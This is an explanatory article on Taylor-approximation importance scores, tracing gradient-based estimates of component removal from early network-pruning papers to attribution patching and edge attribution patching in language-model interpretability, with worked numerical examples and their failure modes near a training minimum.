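# Taylor-approximation importance scores in network pruning and interpretability

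## Removing a component and estimating the effect without removing it

Taylor-approximation importance scores estimate how much a neural network's output would change if someone removed or replaced one part of it. The scores are calculated from derivatives, which a computer can find for every part at once, so nobody has to remove the parts one by one. Engineers who prune networks (delete parts of them to save memory and time) have used such scores since about 1990. Interpretability researchers, who study how a network arrives at its answers, adopted the same calculation in the 2020s under the name attribution patching.

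### Weights, activations and loss

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The intermediate results are called activations, and they vary with the input even though the weights are fixed after training.

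Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. In a convolutional network, the older standard design for images, a layer outputs a stack of grids of activations called feature maps, or channels. Each feature map comes from sliding one small filter of weights across the image.

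Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a channel shared by the whole model: the token's initial vector goes in first, and every later part reads from the stream and adds its result back. According to the architecture summary in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), attention heads carry information from one token position to another, while MLP blocks, which are small two-layer networks, work on each position separately. A head compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at others, and the match determines how much of each position's "value" vector it brings over. An MLP block holds thousands of neurons, each a single activation that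 scales a fixed vector added to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

A *component* is any part of a network that one can remove or replace, whether a weight, a channel, a neuron, an attention head, a learned feature, or an edge between two of these. Attention heads and neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, so a head in an early layer can affect a late neuron directly as well as through the parts between them. Because both add to the stream, *Weight Patching* (2026) treats whole attention heads and single neurons as the same kind of unit, despite their very different sizes.

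### Why anyone removes parts

Pruning is mostly done to reduce the memory, energy and time a network needs. The image classifier ResNet-50 has over 23 million weights and takes more than 95 MB of memory, and GPT-3 had up to 175 billion weights (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*). Phones and cars have little memory and energy to spare. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights, and the scattered zeros it leaves speed up the network only with special hardware or software. Structured pruning deletes whole channels, neurons, heads or layers, which leaves a smaller network that runs faster on any machine. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, adapted the image network AlexNet to recognise 102 species of flowers and then kept only 41% of its feature maps. Accuracy fell from 80.1%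 to 79.8%, and the network ran 1.9 to 2.4 times as fast, depending on the hardware.

Interpretability researchers remove components to learn what a behaviour depends on, rather than to make the model smaller. As in a lesion study in neuroscience, if a behaviour breaks when a component is removed, the behaviour depended on it. Researchers usually hope to find a circuit, a subset of components that produces the behaviour. But activations carry many kinds of information at once. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations hold the fact that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence gives a location. If removing an activation makes the model answer wrongly, the loss of any of these could be the reason.

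Activation patching compares two prompts that differ only in the respect of interest, here the clean Colosseum prompt and "The Louvre is in". We run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. Then we run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activation of a single component with its saved value and let the model compute the rest as usual. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the component is involved in some way in representing which landmark the sentence is about. We repeat this for each component. The choice of contrasting prompt determines what the method can find. If the second prompt had been the Colosseum sentence in Italian, the same steps would have located where the model represents the language of the text, and might not have identified any component involved in recalling the fact.

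The procedure can also be reversed by patching clean activations into a run on the contrasting prompt to see which ones restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose component C works only when A and B both carry the clean information. Corrupting either A or B then breaks C, so patching contrasting values into the clean run finds them both. Patching clean values into the contrasting run one component at a time misses them, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, patching clean values into the contrasting run finds both, and patching contrasting values into the clean run misses them.

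### Zero, an average, or a value from another input

Removing an activation means replacing it with another value, because the later layers still need an input. Ablation uses zero, the activation's average or another uninformative value, while activation patching uses the activation's value on a contrasting input.

Zero is the obvious replacement value for a weight, because a zero weight contributes nothing, but it can cause problems for an activation. A neuron whose activation stays near 5 on every input carries no information about the input, but the later layers have adjusted to that value during training, so setting it to 0 may do a lot of damage. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats the common complaint that the zero point is arbitrary and adds that zeroing can push a model far outside its normal range of activations.

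Replacing the activation with its average over a dataset avoids this, because the neuron in the example would stay near 5. The average removes only the information that varies across the dataset, so the choice of dataset determines what is lost. If all the sentences share one grammatical pattern but mention different names, averaging removes information about the names but keeps information about the grammar.

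Another advantage of using a value from a contrasting input is that the model actually produces it. One can also insert values from many other inputs, one at a time, and average the *effects*. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that this is quite different from inserting the average *activation*. For example, if an activation is −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, and the next step squares it, the average activation is 0 and its square is 0, but the average of the squares is 1.

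In practice, the choice matters more in some cases than in others. Li and Subramani set components to zero in their main experiments, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments using averages instead.

Whatever the new value, the quantity to measure is the same. Write *m* for the metric, the single number whose change one cares about. In pruning this is the loss; in interpretability it is often the difference between two answers' logits, such as "Rome" minus "Paris". The exact removal effect is then

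m(new value) − m(old value),

with everything downstream of the component computed afresh. Pruning researchers call the ranking of components by this quantity the oracle. Molchanov and colleagues distinguish a signed oracle, which prefers to delete components whose removal lowers the loss, from one that goes by the absolute size of the change. To their surprise the absolute version kept accuracy higher as they pruned further.

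### One forward pass per component

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Exact measurement needs a separate one for each component, on each input. VGG-16, the larger image network that Molchanov and colleagues pruned, has 4,224 feature maps, and the oracle requires a pass over the training set for each. With their bird-recognition data, nearly 6,000 training images, that comes to about 25 million forward passes for a single ranking, and the ranking goes stale as soon as one prunes something and retrains. (Finding the best *subset* of feature maps by trial would take 2 to the power of 4,224 evaluations, so nobody considers it.)

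The transformers that Li and Subramani studied, which have 2 to 4 billion weights, contain between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Each task had 1,000 training examples. They used gradient-based estimates because patching every neuron on every example would take hundreds of millions of forward passes per task.

The count grows again if one wants to know where in the text a neuron matters, because the neuron at each token position is then a separate component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model from 2022. At a thousand forward passes a second, removing each node in turn would take a month for a single prompt. More recent work studies learned features instead of neurons. These are patterns of activation that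 an auxiliary network extracts from the model, and there can be millions of them even before counting token positions. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses a gradient-based score to discard most features before interpreting the rest.

### The gradient and the Taylor expansion

Suppose one could turn a component's value up or down with a dial and watch the metric. The gradient is the slope of the metric at the dial's current setting: how much the metric changes per unit of turn, for a very small turn. Multiply the slope by the distance one intends to turn the dial and the result is a forecast. If the metric follows a straight line, the forecast is exact. If the line bends, the forecast goes wrong, and the next thing to know is how fast the slope itself is changing. The Taylor expansion is a way of writing a function as a series of such corrections, each of which uses a higher derivative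 at the starting point:

change in metric = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the displacement, the new value minus the old. When a component is removed by setting it to zero, δ is minus the old value; in patching, δ is the activation on the contrasting prompt minus the activation on the clean one. The gradient g holds the slope for each variable, and the first-order score g·δ is the sum of each slope times its displacement. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entries give the rate at which each slope changes as its own variable moves, and its off-diagonal entries give the rate at which each slope changes as another variable moves. The remainder contains all terms of third order and above.

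If a metric is the square of a single activation and that activation is 2, setting it to 0 changes the metric from 4 to 0, a change of −4. The slope at 2 is 4 and the displacement is −2, so the first-order score is −8, twice the actual change. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4. Adding it gives −4, which is exact because a square's higher derivatives are all zero, but the second-order estimate is generally not exact for real networks.

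When several components are removed together, the first-order estimate of the effect is the sum of their individual scores. Interactions between components appear in the off-diagonal entries of H and in the remainder. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which prunes selected weights to study how language models come to agree with their users, notes that its procedure omits these interactions because it scores weights individually but removes them together.

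### What each method keeps, and what it pays

Most methods keep only one term of the Taylor expansion. First-order pruning scores and attribution patching keep g·δ. Optimal Brain Damage, the 1990 pruning method that much of this literature builds on, keeps the diagonal part of the second-order term. It drops g·δ on the assumption that training has driven the gradient to about zero.

| Method | New value | Terms kept | Runs needed to score every component |
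|---|---|---|---|
| Exact removal | any | all | one forward pass per component and input |
| First-order pruning score | zero | g·δ | one forward and one backward pass per batch of inputs |
| Attribution patching | value from a contrasting input | g·δ | two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair |
| Optimal Brain Damage | zero | ½δᵀHδ, diagonal of H only | roughly double the backward-pass time and memory |
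| Both terms in full | any | g·δ + ½δᵀHδ | the first-order cost plus one Hessian-vector product per component |

The names of importance scores in the pruning literature can be misleading. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) starts from the full Taylor expansion, drops the first-order term, and approximates the Hessian by products of gradients. The resulting score is half the square of gradient times weight. The paper notes that many people then omit the square. This leaves the absolute value of the first-order term that was dropped earlier. The paper calls this version "Taylor importance" and the squared one "Hessian importance", though both use only first derivatives.

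The backward pass makes this estimate efficient because it computes the slope for every component at once, working from the output back to the input. Computing a gradient takes about twice as much computation as evaluating the function alone, according to a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts; *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (2019) cites a looser general upper bound of five times. In both cases, the amount of computation does not depend on the number of components. For the Chinchilla prompt, three passes would be enough to estimate effects that would otherwise take 2.7 billion passes to measure.

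Second derivatives are harder to compute because the number of entries in the Hessian is the square of the number of variables. For the 23 million weights of ResNet-50, that is about 5 × 10¹⁴ entries, or about two petabytes at four bytes each, so nobody builds the full matrix. Pearlmutter (1993) showed how to compute the exact product of the Hessian and a vector without forming the matrix, using about as much computation as another gradient. In theory, such a Hessian-vector product (HVP) takes roughly as much computation as four function evaluations. In the ICLR Blogposts benchmark, an HVP took two to three times as long as a gradient in the software library JAX, and four to five times as long for two transformer models in PyTorch 2.1, whose tools for this were still immature.

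A single Hessian-vector product (HVP) takes little compute, but an HVP with all the displacements in the vector mixes each component's own curvature with its interactions with every other component. Isolating each component's second-order term takes one product per component, which is more compute than removing the component and running the network again. Practical second-order methods therefore approximate these terms. Molchanov and colleagues estimated the diagonal of the Hessian from HVPs with random vectors. Their version of Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long to score components as the first-order method, though they note that with a better implementation it could take only 50% longer.

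This makes it appealing to keep only the first-order term, g·δ. However, Taylor's theorem guarantees a good approximation only for small changes, and removal makes a large one by moving the component from its present value to zero, or to the value it would have had on another prompt. With one variable, the error of the first-order score equals half of δ² times the second derivative at some point between the old and new values. That point is not known in advance, and the gradient at the old value gives no information about the curvature there, so the gradient alone cannot show when the score will predict the actual effect of removal.

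## The first-order score in pruning and in attribution patching

Researchers have derived the first-order score many times since the late 1980s, usually under a new name: relevance, impact, connection sensitivity, mean replacement saliency, head importance, attribution patching. Some started from a Taylor expansion and others from an imaginary switch attached to the component. Up to sign, all the formulas multiply the gradient by the displacement. They differ in which component they score, what value replaces it, and how they average over examples.

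### One derivation for every version

Let *a* be the component's present value and *a′* the value that will replace it. Attach a gate α to the component, so that the network uses

a(α) = a′ + α(a − a′).

With α = 1 the network runs as usual. With α = 0 the component takes its new value. By the chain rule, the slope of the metric with respect to the gate, at α = 1, is g·(a − a′), where g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the component. Removal moves the gate from 1 to 0, a step of −1, so the first-order estimate is

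change in metric ≈ −(dm/dα at α = 1) = g·(a′ − a) = g·δ.

The gate derivative and the first-order score therefore differ only in sign, so their absolute values are equal. If the component is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, g·δ is the sum of the products of matching entries.

For example, a neuron might have an activation of 3 at a point where the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation is 0.5. Setting the activation to zero gives a δ of −3 and an estimate of −1.5. If the activation on a contrasting prompt is 1, patching it in gives a δ of −2 and an estimate of −1. The gate derivative for removal to zero is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is positive because it describes turning the gate up, whereas removal turns it down. If the neuron's average activation over some dataset is also 3, the estimate for replacing the activation with that average is 0. All of these estimates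 use the same gradient, so changing the replacement value doesn't require another backward pass.

The same argument works for a weight *w*. Its gate derivative is w × ∂m/∂w, and the estimate for deleting it is minus that. Deleting a neuron has the same effect as deleting all of its outgoing weights, so the first-order estimates must agree. Suppose the neuron above feeds two others through weights of 2 and −1, and the metric's gradients at the inputs of those two neurons are 0.4 and 0.3. The gradient at the neuron's own activation is then 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.5, as before. The first weight has gradient 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and deleting it changes it by −2, so its estimate is −2.4. The second has gradient 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and changes by +1, so its estimate is +0.9. The two estimates sum to −1.5, which matches the estimate for deleting the neuron.

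Most versions take an absolute value at some stage, and the result depends on which stage. The absolute scores of the two weights add up to 3.3, more than twice the neuron's 1.5. The order also matters when averaging over examples. Suppose removing a component raises the loss by 2 on one example and lowers it by 2 on another. The signed average is 0, which is the change in the average loss. The average of the absolute values is 2, which is closer to how much the component matters on a typical example.

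### Pruning scores from 1988 to 2019

Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, used the gate version for whole units. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid measuring this separately for each unit, they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient α and approximated the relevance by −∂E/∂α at α = 1, where E is the error. The coefficient is only notation, since it always stays at 1. They kept the sign of the score and removed the unit with the smallest value. Because the derivative fluctuated strongly during training, they smoothed it with a running average that gave the latest value a weight of 0.2. They also computed it from a different error function than the one they trained on, because squared error gave poor estimates for outputs close to their targets.

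Mozer and Smolensky's networks were tiny. One had to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains using seven features, though a suitable pair was enough. Trimming the inputs from seven to two by relevance left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would have succeeded 9.5% of the time. At least in this early paper, the same score served both pruning and interpretation. Mozer and Smolensky wanted to make networks smaller and also to understand a network's behaviour in terms of a few rules. They suggested that for the second aim one might prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is always right.

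Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015) derived the score from a Taylor expansion in *PerforatedCNNs*, a paper on making image networks faster. They computed a convolutional layer's output at only some positions of the grid and filled each gap with the nearest computed value. To decide which positions to skip, they estimated the *impact* of each output element, defined as the absolute change in the loss if that element became zero. They summed the impacts over all channels at a position and averaged over the training images. Their formula begins with a general displacement, new value minus old value, as attribution patching does, and then sets the new value to zero. This is slightly odd, because the accelerated network fills the gap with a neighbour's value, which the general formula could have used directly.

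The approximation was still useful. In the second convolutional layer of AlexNet, choosing positions by impact worked better than the alternatives tested, though in the third layer a regular grid also did very well. After retraining, a network that skipped four fifths of the positions in the second layer ran that layer 4.2 times as fast on an ordinary processor, and its error was 0.9 percentage points higher. Figurnov and colleagues alternated between skipping more positions and recalculating the impacts, because perforating one layer changes the impacts in all the others.

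Molchanov and colleagues applied the same product, activation times gradient, to whole feature maps. For each image they averaged the product over all positions in the map, took the absolute value, and then averaged over images. Removing a map sets all of its positions to zero at once, so positive and negative contributions within the map offset each other to first order, and it makes sense to add them before taking the absolute value. A sum of absolute values, as in the impact measure, is always at least as large as the absolute value of the sum. For example, if two elements contribute +2 and −1.9, removing both changes the loss by about 0.1, but their absolute values add up to 3.9.

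Raw scores also tend to differ in scale from layer to layer, so Molchanov and colleagues divided each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. Every map in a layer has the same number of positions, so this also cancels the division by that number in the average. They ignored the remainder of the expansion mainly because it takes too much computation, and partly because they expected ReLU to keep the second-order term small.

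*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) used the gate derivative to prune single weights from a network once, before training. The score is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient. Optimal Brain Damage drops this first-order term because the gradient is near zero after training, a reason that doesn't apply to an untrained network. Lee and colleagues reported that their very sparse networks, after standard training, reached virtually the same accuracy as the full networks on three small image datasets. A weight has the same value for all examples, and training software normally returns the gradient of the average loss, so contributions of opposite sign from different examples cancel before the absolute value is taken. With activations, which differ from example to example, one can take the absolute value before averaging.

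### Replacing a unit with its average

All of these scores estimate the effect of replacement by zero. Mozer and Smolensky had pointed out that a unit with nearly constant activity is dispensable, because biases in the units it feeds can do its job. But the estimated effect of setting such a unit to zero can still be large. Evci (2018) built a score around this case in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at New York University. If a unit always outputs 5, one can delete it and add 5 times its outgoing weights to the biases of the next layer without changing what the network computes. When the output varies, one can use its mean instead.

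Evci called the exact quantity the *mean replacement penalty*: the absolute change in the loss on each example when the unit's output becomes its mean over a validation set, summed over the examples. The first-order estimate, *mean replacement saliency*, is

|(mean output − output on this example) × gradient|.

During the forward pass, the program subtracts each unit's mean from its outputs and stores the differences. During the backward pass, it multiplies these differences by the gradients. In interpretability terms, the result is a first-order estimate of the effect of mean ablation.

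Evci used the score to find "dead" units, those that can be replaced with a constant without affecting the loss, and pruned a small digit-recognition network to a fifth of its size. He took the mean before the unit's nonlinear function because that was easier to program, although he thought taking it afterwards would probably do less damage. The two choices converge as the output's variance shrinks. He also doubted that the mean is always the right constant. His example was a unit with the S-shaped tanh function, whose output may usually be near −1 or near 1, so that its mean is a value it rarely takes.

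### Attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, brought the score to transformers. They multiplied each attention head's output by a mask variable, equal to 1 in the normal network, and defined the head's importance as the absolute derivative of the loss with respect to that variable, averaged over examples. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the head's output times the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Because the same mask variable applies at every token position, these products are summed over positions before the absolute value is taken. They found it crucial to take the absolute value for each example before averaging, so that large positive and negative values would not cancel.

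They had reason to expect that many heads were expendable. When they removed the heads in a translation model's encoder one at a time, only 8 of the 96 removals changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount, and half of those improved it. When they removed heads starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of all the translation model's heads and 40% of those in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, without noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply beyond that point. Pruning half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster.

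The head score is still in use. *Entropy Meets Importance*, a pruning paper from October 2025, takes it as the baseline to improve on. The paper reports that pruning by this score removes heads mainly from the lower layers, and that the removals spread across lower, middle and upper layers when a term is added for how concentrated each head's attention is.

### From pruning scores to circuits

Some researchers applied pruning scores to interpretability with little change. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used the SNIP score to extract circuits from image networks. The score was appealing because it had worked in a single step without fine-tuning. Retraining a pruned network is fine when the goal is a smaller network, but it would alter the computation that an interpretability researcher is trying to explain. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in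 Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) used the head importance score to study which heads specialise in which tasks. The researchers pruned the most important heads for each task, whereas Michel and colleagues had pruned the least important ones to show that heads are redundant.

The score needed more adaptation before it could estimate activation patching. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by exact patching. It goes through the edges between components one by one, replaces each edge's value with the value from a contrasting prompt, and leaves the edge out if the output probabilities change by less than a threshold. As a baseline, they adapted the score of Michel and colleagues, which they called HISP, for "head importance score for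 pruning".

Conmy and colleagues made three changes. They replaced the loss with an arbitrary metric. They extended the score from head outputs to the query, key and value vectors inside each head and to the outputs of MLP blocks. And they let the mask variable interpolate between a component's value on the normal prompt, at 1, and its value on the contrasting prompt, at 0, where the original mask had faded the head out to nothing. The last change is the one that matters most here, because it turns an estimate of deletion into an estimate of patching. The importance of component C becomes the average over prompt pairs of

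|(C on the normal prompt − C on the contrasting prompt) · gradient of the metric at C|,

with the gradient taken on the normal prompt. For the neuron with activation 3 and contrasting value 1, this gives |2 × 0.5| = 1, while the original head score would give 1.5. Conmy and colleagues kept the pruning literature's normalisation by layer, and noted that apart from the absolute value their formula is equivalent to attribution patching.

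Nanda had reached that formula by a different route in *Attribution Patching*, an online write-up of a project he began at the AI company Anthropic. (Later papers date it to either 2022 or 2023.) He started from activation patching and argued that patching one activation should be a small, local change to the model, so a linear approximation should give about the same answer. In his experience, the approximation worked fairly well for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and badly for the whole residual stream. He estimated that scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, takes about 30,000 times less computation this way than patching each one.

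Nanda worked in the opposite direction to HISP. He took the gradient on the contrasting run and estimated the effect of inserting the clean value there. In the running example, the displacement is then 3 − 1 = +2. If the gradient on the contrasting prompt is 0.8, restoring the clean value has an estimated effect of +1.6, whereas removing it from the clean run had an estimated effect of −1. These estimates could both be accurate, since exact patching isn't symmetric either.

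Because the estimate is linear, scores within a layer can be added. The score of an attention layer is the sum of the scores of its heads, the score of an MLP block is the sum over its neurons, and the score of a component across a prompt is the sum over token positions. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because the gradient at an early head already includes the effect that travels through a later head, and the sum would count that effect twice. Nanda recommended the method for exploration, to decide which activations to patch exactly. For that use, he worried more about near-zero scores for components that matter than about exaggerated scores, which exact patching would correct.

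### Edges

A component's score measures how much it matters but doesn't identify which later components use its output. That requires scoring edges, which far outnumber components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) showed how to score every edge from the same three passes, a method they called *edge attribution patching* (EAP).

The method depends on the residual stream. What a later component reads from the stream is a sum of the outputs of all the earlier ones, so a small change in any term of the sum has the same effect as an equal change in the total. The gradient with respect to an edge is therefore just the gradient with respect to the input of the component at its far end, and the backward pass calculates that anyway. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

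Attribution patching scores the edge from component u to component v as (output of u on the contrasting prompt − output of u on the clean prompt) · (gradient of the metric at the input of v, on the clean prompt).

The two forward passes give one activation difference for each sender, and the backward pass gives one gradient for each receiver. Scoring an edge then takes only a dot product of its sender's difference and its receiver's gradient.

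Suppose head A writes 4 into the stream on the clean prompt and 2 on the contrasting one, head B writes 1 and 2, and a later component C reads both. If the gradient at C's input is 0.5, the edge from A to C scores −2 × 0.5 = −1 and the edge from B to C scores +0.5. Their sum, −0.5, estimates the effect of replacing both contributions to C at once. If A also feeds a component D, where the gradient is 0.1, the edge from A to D scores −0.2. If C and D are the only readers of A's output, the score for patching A as a whole is the sum of its two edge scores, −1.2.

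To obtain a circuit, Syed and colleagues averaged each edge's absolute score over prompt pairs and kept the *k* edges with the highest averages. In 2023 they tested the method on three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand, in small models such as GPT-2 small. EAP recovered the known edges better than ACDC on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third when it used its preferred metric. They pointed out that it was odd for an approximation to patching to beat an algorithm based on exact patching, and warned that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard for comparison.

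Later work has been less favourable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC with EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP that averages gradients along the path between the old and new values, and went back to ACDC. In models with more than 160 million weights, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. This test measures whether a circuit can do the task when everything outside it is patched, rather than whether a method recovers known edges. On this test, the exact method was clearly worth the extra computation.

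The table lists the versions in terms of the choices that distinguish them.

| Version | Component | New value | Sign and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozer and Smolensky, relevance | unit | zero | signed; running average during training |
| Figurnov and colleagues, impact | position in a convolutional layer | zero | absolute value per element, summed over channels, averaged over images |
| Molchanov and colleagues, Taylor criterion | feature map | zero | averaged over positions, then absolute value, then averaged over images |
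| Lee and colleagues, connection sensitivity | weight | zero | absolute value of weight times gradient |
| Evci, mean replacement saliency | unit | its mean | absolute value per example |
| Michel and colleagues, head importance | attention head | zero | absolute value per example, then averaged |
| Conmy and colleagues, HISP | query, key or value vector; MLP output | value on the contrasting prompt | absolute value per prompt pair, then averaged |
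| Nanda, attribution patching | any activation | clean value, inserted into the contrasting run | signed |
| Syed and colleagues, EAP | edge | value on the contrasting prompt | absolute value per prompt pair, then averaged |

Kramár and colleagues, who applied attribution patching to much larger models, also average the absolute values of the estimates over prompt pairs. But they define a component's exact contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. If patching a component changes the metric by +2 on one pair and −2 on another, its exact contribution is 0, while the estimate is 2 even if both linear forecasts are perfect. They average absolute values in the estimate to reduce the risk that effects of opposite sign cancel and hide an important component.

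### Acknowledged debts and independent discoveries

Several of these authors say where they got the idea. Molchanov and colleagues trace the core of their method to Optimal Brain Damage, and describe the impact measure of Figurnov and colleagues as similar work done independently. Michel and colleagues say their head importance is equivalent to the Taylor method in Molchanov and colleagues' paper, and follow that paper's advice on normalisation. Evci credits his supervisor, Léon Bottou, with the efficient approximation to mean replacement. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* points out that SNIP's criterion is older than SNIP itself, and credits Lee and colleagues with showing that it works on untrained networks.

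The clearest link from pruning to interpretability is HISP, which Conmy and colleagues presented as an adaptation of Michel's score. Syed and colleagues took their approximation from Nanda and cited Michel only among earlier heuristics for finding circuits. A year later, Kramár and colleagues credited the Taylor step jointly to Figurnov, Molchanov and Nanda, placing the pruning papers and attribution patching in a single lineage.

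Other methods are linked only by their resemblance. The coefficient that Mozer and Smolensky attached to units in 1988 has the same form as the masks of 2018 and 2019, but anyone who differentiates a network's loss with respect to a switch will get the same expression. Independent discovery was common from the start. Mozer and Smolensky mention that Yann LeCun, who co-wrote Optimal Brain Damage, had already developed a procedure much like theirs for individual connections.

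### Attribution scores used for pruning

Methods developed for interpretation have also been used for pruning. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) proposed scoring each attention link between two tokens by its contribution to the model's final decision, mainly to show how information from different words interacts inside a transformer. As one application, the researchers turned the link scores into a score for each attention head and pruned the lowest-scoring heads first. The results were about as good as those of the first-order Taylor score.

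Both methods did much better than ranking heads by the measured drop in accuracy when each one is removed. Michel and colleagues also found that pruning by their gradient score was faster than pruning by the measured change in performance, and that the pruned models performed better. The estimate can beat the measurement because the two rankings use different quantities. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so many heads have almost the same measured difference, and their order is a matter of chance. A gradient score reflects small changes in the loss on every example, even when the answer stays the same. Each head's difference is also measured by removing it from an otherwise complete model, whereas later in pruning dozens of other heads are already gone.

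## When the gradient vanishes or averages out

Pruning usually starts after training, which is a bad time to use a first-order score. Training reduces the average loss, and if it reaches a minimum, the gradient of that loss is zero for every weight, and so is the gradient times any displacement.

A loss with a single weight θ shows how far off the estimate can be. Let

L = ½h(θ − θ*)²,

where θ* is the best value of the weight and h is the second derivative. The gradient is h(θ − θ*), which is zero at θ*. Setting the weight to zero raises the loss from 0 to ½hθ*². If h = 4 and θ* = 3, removal costs 18, but the first-order estimate is 0. The estimate would also be 0 for a weight with h = 0, which one could delete for free, so the score can't even rank the two.

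Stopping slightly away from the minimum doesn't help much. At θ = 3.1 the gradient is 0.4 and the displacement is −3.1, so the forecast is a fall in loss of 1.24 on removal. At θ = 2.9 the forecast is a rise of 1.16. The actual rise is 17.98 in both cases.

Estimates for whole units have the same problem. A neuron's estimate is the sum of the estimates for its outgoing weights, so if those all average to zero over the training examples, the neuron's does too, however much its activation varies between examples. This argument applies only to the loss that training minimised. The difference between two logits need not be flat at the end of training, so attribution patching with that metric usually avoids the problem.

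### What pruning researchers did about it

Mozer and Smolensky trained on squared error but computed relevance from a linear error, the absolute distance between output and target. Suppose the target is 1, the output is 0.99, and removing a unit would lower the output to 0.5. The squared error would rise from 0.0001 to 0.25, but its slope at 0.99 is only −0.02, so multiplying the slope by the exact change in output predicts a rise of just 0.0098. The linear error has a slope of −1 there, and the same calculation gives 0.49, which is exactly how much the linear error would rise. However, the linear error only fixes the slope of the error with respect to the output. If the output unit uses an S-shaped function, that function is also nearly flat close to 1, so it still shrinks the gradient that passes through it.

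Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) relies on the second-order term instead, which in the one-weight example is ½hθ*², the exact cost of removal.

Molchanov and colleagues kept the first-order term but took its absolute value on each example before averaging. Write *y* for the activation times the gradient on one example. After enough training the average of *y* tends to zero, but its values on single examples still vary. If *y* follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is

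E|y| = 2 ∫₀^∞ y · e^(−y²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dy = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

If *y* is normally distributed with mean zero, its absolute value has a half-normal distribution, and the score E|y| is proportional to the standard deviation σ. (The paper calls it proportional to the variance, but the formula gives the standard deviation.) The paper justifies the formula by assuming that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, but the exact factor also requires *y* to be normal. If *y* is 0 on 99% of examples and +10 or −10 equally often on the rest, σ is 1 but E|y| is only 0.1. A component that matters a lot on rare inputs therefore gets a much lower score than one whose *y* is normal with the same standard deviation.

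Averaging the absolute values of the per-example estimates captures their spread, but this helps only when the examples' gradients have different signs. Suppose one training example has its lowest loss at θ = 2 and another at θ = 4, both with h = 4. The average loss is lowest at θ = 3, where the two gradients are +4 and −4. The estimated changes in loss from deleting the weight are −12 and +12. Their average is 0, but their average size is 12, which is closer to the true increase in average loss, 18. If both examples instead have their lowest loss at θ = 3, both gradients are zero there, so the average size is also 0, although deleting the weight still increases the average loss by 18.

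The absolute score therefore also fails in a network that fits every training example perfectly. Molchanov and colleagues' bird-recognition network came fairly close to a perfect fit, with a training loss of 0.00461, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.5% for the right species. Even so, their score ranked its feature maps more accurately than any other criterion they tried. With a logarithmic loss, the gradients shrink as the probability approaches 1 but don't reach zero, and the ranking depends only on their relative sizes.

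### Networks that have not converged

OBD needs the gradient to be zero, but often it isn't. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* that people commonly stop training early, before the network overfits, or use other regularisation such as dropout. There is then no reason to assume the weights have reached a minimum of the training loss.

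With weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, training minimises L + ½λθ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the gradient of L is −λθ rather than zero, so the first-order estimate for deleting the weight is (−λθ)(−θ) = λθ². If λ is the same for every weight, this score ranks weights by size alone. Magnitude pruning, a popular method that deletes the smallest weights, produces the same ranking without needing a gradient.

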